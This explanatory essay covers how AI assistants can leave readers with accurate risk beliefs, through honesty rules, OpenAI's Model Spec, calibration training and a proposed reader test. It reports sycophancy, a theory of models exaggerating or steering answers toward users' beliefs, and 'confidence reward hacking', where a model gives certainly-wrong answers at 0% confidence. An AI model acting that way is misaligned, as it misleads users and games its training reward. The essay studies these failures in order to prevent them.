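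| Rule | Possible reply to the reader | What the reader believes |
|---|---|---|
| Say only true things | "The risk is 3%." | 9% |
| Produce the right belief by any means | "The risk is 1%." | 3% |
| Produce the right belief with any true statements | "Many people take it happily for years." The assistant hides the regulator's warning. | Perhaps about 3%, but with a false picture of the evidence |
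| Produce the right belief with true statements, chosen in a way the reader could know about | "It's 3 in 100, which is a third of the 9% you mentioned." | About 3%, if the reader accepts the correction |

The last rule seems the best of the four. To follow it here, the assistant must ask the reader what they now think the risk is. Doctors and nurses use a similar method called *teach-back*, in which patients explain in their own words what they have just heard. If the reader answers "9%", the assistant can truthfully reply that the real figure is a third of that.

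Under this rule, some readers will go on believing 9% whatever true things the assistant tells them. One of them might refuse an operation they need, and some moral philosophers would accept a lie to prevent that. The case for a strict rule is stronger for an assistant than for a friend, because the same model talks to millions of people and a habit of lying would affect them all. The rule still allows the assistant to adjust a number when the reader has asked it to. If the reader says, "I always triple risks, so please divide them by three for me," the assistant can answer "1% on your scale" without deceiving anyone.

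### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two are relevant here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. True statements alone don't achieve the second aim, because a user who still thinks the risk is 1 in 10 when it is 4 in 100,000 is badly placed to choose.

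Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a relevant passage from the updated spec. OpenAI wants a model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or consequences they have overlooked, and to raise these when appropriate. But it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its judgment for the user's. The passage is about people's wishes and decisions, but an assistant that secretly divided risks by three would also be substituting its judgment for the user's.

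Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and listed selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts among the ways of doing so. It also defined lying to include deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This rule is close to the second premise, and the injury rate in the supplement case would usually be such information. But the word "deliberately" makes OpenAI's rule narrower. An assistant that never considered the injury rate would not have broken the rule, even if its developer could have foreseen the result.

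Under the same rules, saying "1%" to the reader who triples risks would be a lie. OpenAI ruled out even white lies, such as assuring an anxious user who cheated on their girlfriend that she will forgive them. It also said the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question.

Truthfulness is only a default in the Spec, however. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that explicit instructions can override it, but that a model should not drift from it because of hints in the conversation. The 2025 version of the Spec let developers give such instructions too, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. OpenAI promised easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encouraged outside developers to provide it. A user might therefore get a less complete answer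 about the supplement from a shop's chatbot than from ChatGPT.

OpenAI also acknowledges in the 2026 article that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how well they follow it. OpenAI also continues to revise the Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. These could include a user's assumption that one story proves a supplement dangerous.

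Consistent with this argument, the 2025 version advised models, as a rule of thumb, to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. At the time, OpenAI also advised models to express their own uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asked for them, though it allowed ranges for uncertain quantities. An assistant could write that the supplement causes "between zero and 4 extra injuries per 100,000 people", but by default it would not say that it was 84% sure the supplement was the more dangerous kind. That seems a mistake when the evidence supports a definite figure, because readers can't infer 84% from "I think".

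In that version, OpenAI also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking has no separate place for a right answer that misleads. "Yes, it can injure the liver" would rank at the top because it is confident and correct, but it doesn't tell a frightened user how often that happens. Only the rule against withholding information would count against it.

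## Training and testing assistants for proportionate belief change

Developers could reward an assistant for the beliefs its answers produce. Training usually rewards it for answers that people prefer, and people may prefer answers that leave them with the wrong belief.

### What ratings reward

Someone frightened by a story of liver failure may well prefer the answer that shares their fear. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) list three established explanations for sycophancy: raters tend to choose the answer that agrees with the user, users often favour assistants that agree with them, and sycophancy grows as models get larger and learn to follow instructions. Raters may also favour answers that sound sure or explain at length, since Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations raise people's confidence.

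*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two versions told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. In a test where a user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. The objective version received lower average ratings than the baseline on five-point scales for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

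Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have been less warm. But training a model on such ratings would push it away from the version that held best to correct answers. People also became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. That would be an improvement for a user whom a story has made too sure.

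Cheng and Reshidi show that sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement. In their theory, a company wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. Suppose a user expects some quantity to be 0, and the model finds evidence pointing to 10. A very reliable model should stay close to the evidence and answer 8, while a less reliable one should allow for error and answer 5. To make the less reliable model look very reliable, the company will have it exaggerate and answer more than 5. Exaggerating remains the company's best policy even if users check every answer. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what the user already believes, where they are less likely to be checked.

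A frightened user might check a reassuring answer about the supplement but accept an alarming one unchecked. The theory has not been tested on real companies, and it assumes that they care only about looking reliable. Under that assumption, truthful reporting is never a company's best policy, no matter how users check. A reward for honest answers therefore has to depend on whether the answers are true as well as on what users think of the assistant.

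### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* grades a forecast against what happens. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The *Brier score* is strictly proper. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

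Suppose the true probability of some harm is 2%. One answer leaves the reader believing 20%, and another leaves the reader believing 3%. The expected scores are:

- At 20%: 0.02 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.98 × 0.20² ≈ 0.052
- At 3%: 0.02 × (1 − 0.03)² + 0.98 × 0.03² ≈ 0.020

A reader who believed exactly 2% would score 0.0196, the best possible. In general, for a true probability p and a forecast f:

**expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²**

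No answer can reduce the first term, but the second grows with the reader's error in either direction. This reward would therefore be higher for the answer that leads to 3%, even if every sentence in both answers were true.

Some plausible scoring rules are not proper, meaning that they can give a wrong forecast a better expected score than the correct one. Suppose a developer scored readers by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. If the true risk of a harm were 2%, a reader who forecast 0% would have an expected score of 0.020, while a reader who forecast 2% would have 0.039. Training on that score would encourage the assistant to persuade people that rare harms never happen.

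The Brier score also works poorly for very rare harms. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the reader believes it is 1 in 100,000, the expected Brier score is only about 0.1% worse than the best possible. The expected *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability the reader gave to what happened, is about 46% worse. The logarithmic score is therefore better for an injury rate like the one in the supplement case.

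### Training on the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model using a proper scoring rule to score the forecasts readers would make from its texts. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its texts let readers make calibrated forecasts. For example, 40% of the answers to which readers give a 40% probability should be correct. Because the definition concerns the reader's forecasts, it can apply to a long text that makes many claims and hedges some of them in words.

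The researchers took questions with known answers from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and turned each into a request for a paragraph. A question about the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel became a request to write about that book. They then trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. **Summary distillation.** The model wrote many paragraphs for each request. A second model combined them into one, and stated its confidence in each claim according to how many of the paragraphs had made it. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary would express high confidence in it. The researchers trained Llama to write such summaries directly.
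2. **Reinforcement learning.** Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. One part of the simulated reader listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and another gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so 75% earned −0.29 and 5% earned −3.0. A penalty kept Llama from drifting too far from its first-stage version.

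They compared the result with a Llama model that they had trained, also by reinforcement learning, to give correct answers. To measure *calibration error*, they grouped readers' forecasts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Readers and questions | Trained for correct answers | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers, trivia | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
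| Simulated readers, trivia | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Simulated readers, science exams | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Simulated readers, biomedicine | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |

Human readers were about equally accurate with either model (60.1% and 59.6%), so the main benefit was that they could better judge how far to trust an answer. Much of the improvement came from the first stage, which used no simulated reader. On the biomedical questions, the closest to the supplement case, readers' confidence was still off by an average of 34 percentage points.

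The experiment did not reproduce what makes vivid cases difficult. Readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew about the answer, whereas our user already has a belief shaped by a story. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to read. The reward also depended on whether a fact was right, so the experiment did not test whether readers could judge how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim.

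Training of this kind may also make answers vaguer. When writing biographies, the models that had learned to express confidence made more claims that were correct but imprecise, which Band and colleagues think raised their accuracy. An assistant might similarly say that the supplement "can affect the liver" without saying how often. To prevent this, the developer should choose the questions that readers answer afterwards and include one about the rate.

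### Rewards for the model's own confidence

Most later methods train the confidence that a model states, without measuring what a reader believes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With that reward, a guess that has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence:

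**reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²**

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The same guess now earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, and −0.63 if it states 90%. On questions that required combining several passages, calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with the usual one, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

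Several other methods use related rewards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also accounts for the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If a developer doubles the Brier term, a model that has a 30% chance of being right, and says so, earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They identified which rewards prevent it and showed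 that it can happen in practice with those that don't. A developer who combined a reward for readers' calibration with one for helpfulness would need to check for similar loopholes.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to how consistent their answers were. They drew ten answers to each question and added a hedge based on how many agreed, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" for over 90%. The best version of the method raised three models' scores from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 means hedges match consistency perfectly and 0.5 means they are unrelated to it. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

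Training an assistant to match its confidence to the consistency of its answers can make it overstate weak evidence. A model trained on many retellings of a single case of liver failure in someone taking a supplement might call the supplement dangerous every time it is asked, and this method would then teach it to sound certain.

### Training on Bayesian examples

A model also has to learn how far evidence should move its own estimates. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a flight-recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the assistant chooses one of three flights for a simulated user, then sees which one the user prefers. From the user's choices, it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration and other features.

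The researchers trained one copy of each model on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule. The program was often wrong in early rounds because it had little evidence. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B chose correctly 37% of the time without training, 61% after training on the user's actual choices and 76% after training on the program's recommendations. The program itself was correct 81% of the time. The benefit carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

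Educated guesses teach a model better than correct answers do. Qiu and colleagues had expected the guesses to teach it to stay uncertain until it had enough evidence. The same reasoning applies to the supplement. If it later turns out to be dangerous, training on the correct answer would reward an assistant for calling it dangerous after a single story that someone had gone looking for, whereas training on Bayesian examples would reward the assistant for staying near 5% until better evidence arrived.

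In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what such training changes inside Gemma. The Bayesian-trained model made the same choice as the ideal program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct choices. Its internal activity also matched the program's beliefs about the user more closely. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs into the other model made the other model's choices more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the Bayesian-trained model. So the training seems to have improved both the beliefs and how the model used them.

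*BASIL* (2025) describes a version of preference training in which the preferred answer is the one closer to the result of Bayes' rule, regardless of which answer users like. Suppose a model assigns a prior of 5% to H, the higher injury rate, and a likelihood ratio of 10 to a report. An answer of 30% would then be preferred to one of 60%, because the correct result is 34%. But the method takes the prior and likelihoods from the model, so it rewards consistency with the model's own estimates. If the model wrongly assigned a magazine story a ratio of 100, the training would reward it for moving to 84%.

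### A proposed test with paired stories

Researchers would have to measure readers' beliefs to find out whether any of this training helps with vivid cases. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which tests what people know before and after they read science news, is a precedent. The test described here is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

Participants first learn that 5 of every 100 supplements like this one injure 1 user in 1,000, while the rest injure 1 in 100,000. The test then has four steps:

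1. Participants say how likely they think it is that this supplement is one of the dangerous ones.
2. Half of them read a detailed story of a user whose liver failed. The other half do not.
3. All of them ask the assistant whether the supplement is dangerous, and read its answer. The assistant has the same statistics for both groups: of about 4,650 users drawn at random, one had a liver injury. That user is the patient in the story.
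4. Participants give their estimate again at once, and once more the next day, because people forget statistics faster than stories.

The one injury and the thousands of unharmed users cancel out, so everyone should stay at 5%. The story adds nothing, because the statistics already include the patient. For each participant, the researchers compute:

**excess movement = ln(odds after) − ln(odds before) − ln(likelihood ratio)**

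The likelihood ratio covers all the evidence, and here it is about 1. A positive result means that the participant has moved too far towards thinking the supplement dangerous, and a negative one means the opposite. The results for one assistant might look like this:

| | Without the story | With the story | Difference in log odds | Story treated as a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1 |
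| At once | 5% | 10% | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Next day | 6% | 15% | 1.02 | 2.8 |

Measuring belief change in percentage points would be misleading, because a rise from 5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.1, but a rise from 50% to 55% takes only 1.2. Log odds, however, are infinite for anyone who answers 0% or 100%. Band and colleagues avoided the logarithmic score in their evaluation for a similar reason. Researchers could ask for a number out of 1,000 and decide in advance how to treat the extremes, for example by counting 0 as 0.5.

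A third group should read the story and the raw statistics without the assistant's answer, to show how much of the story's effect the answer removes. Some participants should give no estimate at the start, since stating a belief may make people reluctant to change it. The test would also need about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 in log odds 80% of the time, if participants' log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5.

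An assistant could pass this test by persuading people to disregard every story. A second pair of conditions should therefore use a case that justifies a large change in belief. All participants learn that a researcher picked one user at random and found a liver injury that the supplement had caused. Half read this in a single line, and half read a long story with the same evidence. Both groups should move from 5% to 84%, so an assistant that dismisses anecdotes would fail.

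### Testing for missing sample sizes

A similar test could show whether an assistant conveys the amount of evidence. Researchers would give it two reports that differ only in sample size, one in which 8 of 10 users slept better and one in which 800 of 1,000 did. A simple program can check whether each answer includes the number of users.

To test whether readers have understood the sample size, the researchers would tell them that two more users noticed no benefit, then ask for a new estimate. The estimate should fall by about 11 percentage points after the small report, but hardly at all after the large one. If both groups lower their estimates by the same amount, the assistant's answers have failed to convey the difference between the reports, even if every answer included the sample size. Another version would omit the number of users from the report to test whether the assistant points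 this out.

### Looking for bias in the text

Testing people is slow, so developers may want a model to look for passages that could mislead readers. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Trained annotators marked 50 news articles for nine "triggers" of bias, including the identifiable victim effect from the research on charitable giving. Six leading models then tried to find the same triggers.

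The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 1, counting both missed triggers and false alarms. After seeing ten example articles, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 for recognising which triggers an article contained, not far below the agreement of 0.75 between the two human annotators. But the best model scored 0.22 for finding the passages that contained the triggers, compared with 0.50 between the annotators. For the identifiable victim effect, the models averaged 0.09, although only seven articles contained it.

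The models often reacted to surface features. They reported negativity bias in 39 articles on average, while the agreed labels marked it in 23, and in one article all six models flagged a plain report of a death toll. If a developer used such a detector as a reward, an assistant might learn to avoid the words "liver failure" and still give the user no idea how common it is. The annotators often disagreed too, and nobody measured whether the marked passages changed readers' beliefs. A detector like this could help developers choose which answers to test on people, but it couldn't replace those tests.

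### How the training could go wrong

Training on readers' beliefs takes far more readings than people could provide, so developers would need simulated readers, which may lack human biases. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* reports that people and GPT-5 reason differently about probability. If a simulated reader correctly ignores a story that the statistics already include, its final estimate will be 5% whether the assistant's answer is good or bad, and the assistant won't learn the difference between them. Simulated readers closely matched human readers in Band and colleagues' experiment, but this is only limited reassurance because the experiment had no stories and many explicit percentages.

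Developers could fit simulated readers to human data. *KnowledgeGain* adjusts its simulated readers until the distribution of their answers, including "I don't know", matches people's, and has them answer without looking back at the article. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses three small models to judge how confident a text will sound to people, and checks their judgments against human ratings. For vivid cases, the human data could come from the paired-story test. But if simulated readers exaggerate risks as people do, training would reward an assistant for understating them, as with the reader who triples every risk. Training would therefore need a separate rule that excludes false or selectively misleading answers before scoring the rest.

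Blanket hedging is another risk, and calibration alone doesn't prevent it. Suppose half of an assistant's claims have a 95% chance of being true and the other half 55%. If it hedges them all equally and readers give each claim a 75% chance, the readers are perfectly calibrated, because 75% of the claims are true. But they can't tell the strong claims from the weak ones. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.188, compared with 0.148 for readers who know which claims are which. Developers should therefore train on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and use calibration error only as an additional check.

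The choice of training examples could cause over-correction. Suppose nine in ten stories have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the rest have a ratio of 100. An assistant that persuades readers to ignore every story will be right nine times out of ten, and its average error will be only 0.46 in log odds. But readers who start at 5% will stay there when a strong case should move them to 84%. Developers should report results for strong and weak cases separately, because an assistant could have a good average and still dismiss warnings like the first reports about thalidomide.

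In the paired-story test, the correct belief follows from how researchers construct the problem, but for a real magazine story, experts may disagree about how the journalist found the patient, and therefore about the likelihood ratio and the reference answer. If they put the ratio anywhere between 1 and 10, a developer could accept any final belief between 5% and 34% from a user who started at 5%, and penalise only beliefs outside that range. This would leave some errors uncorrected, but choosing a single figure would train the assistant to move millions of users towards one side of an open question.
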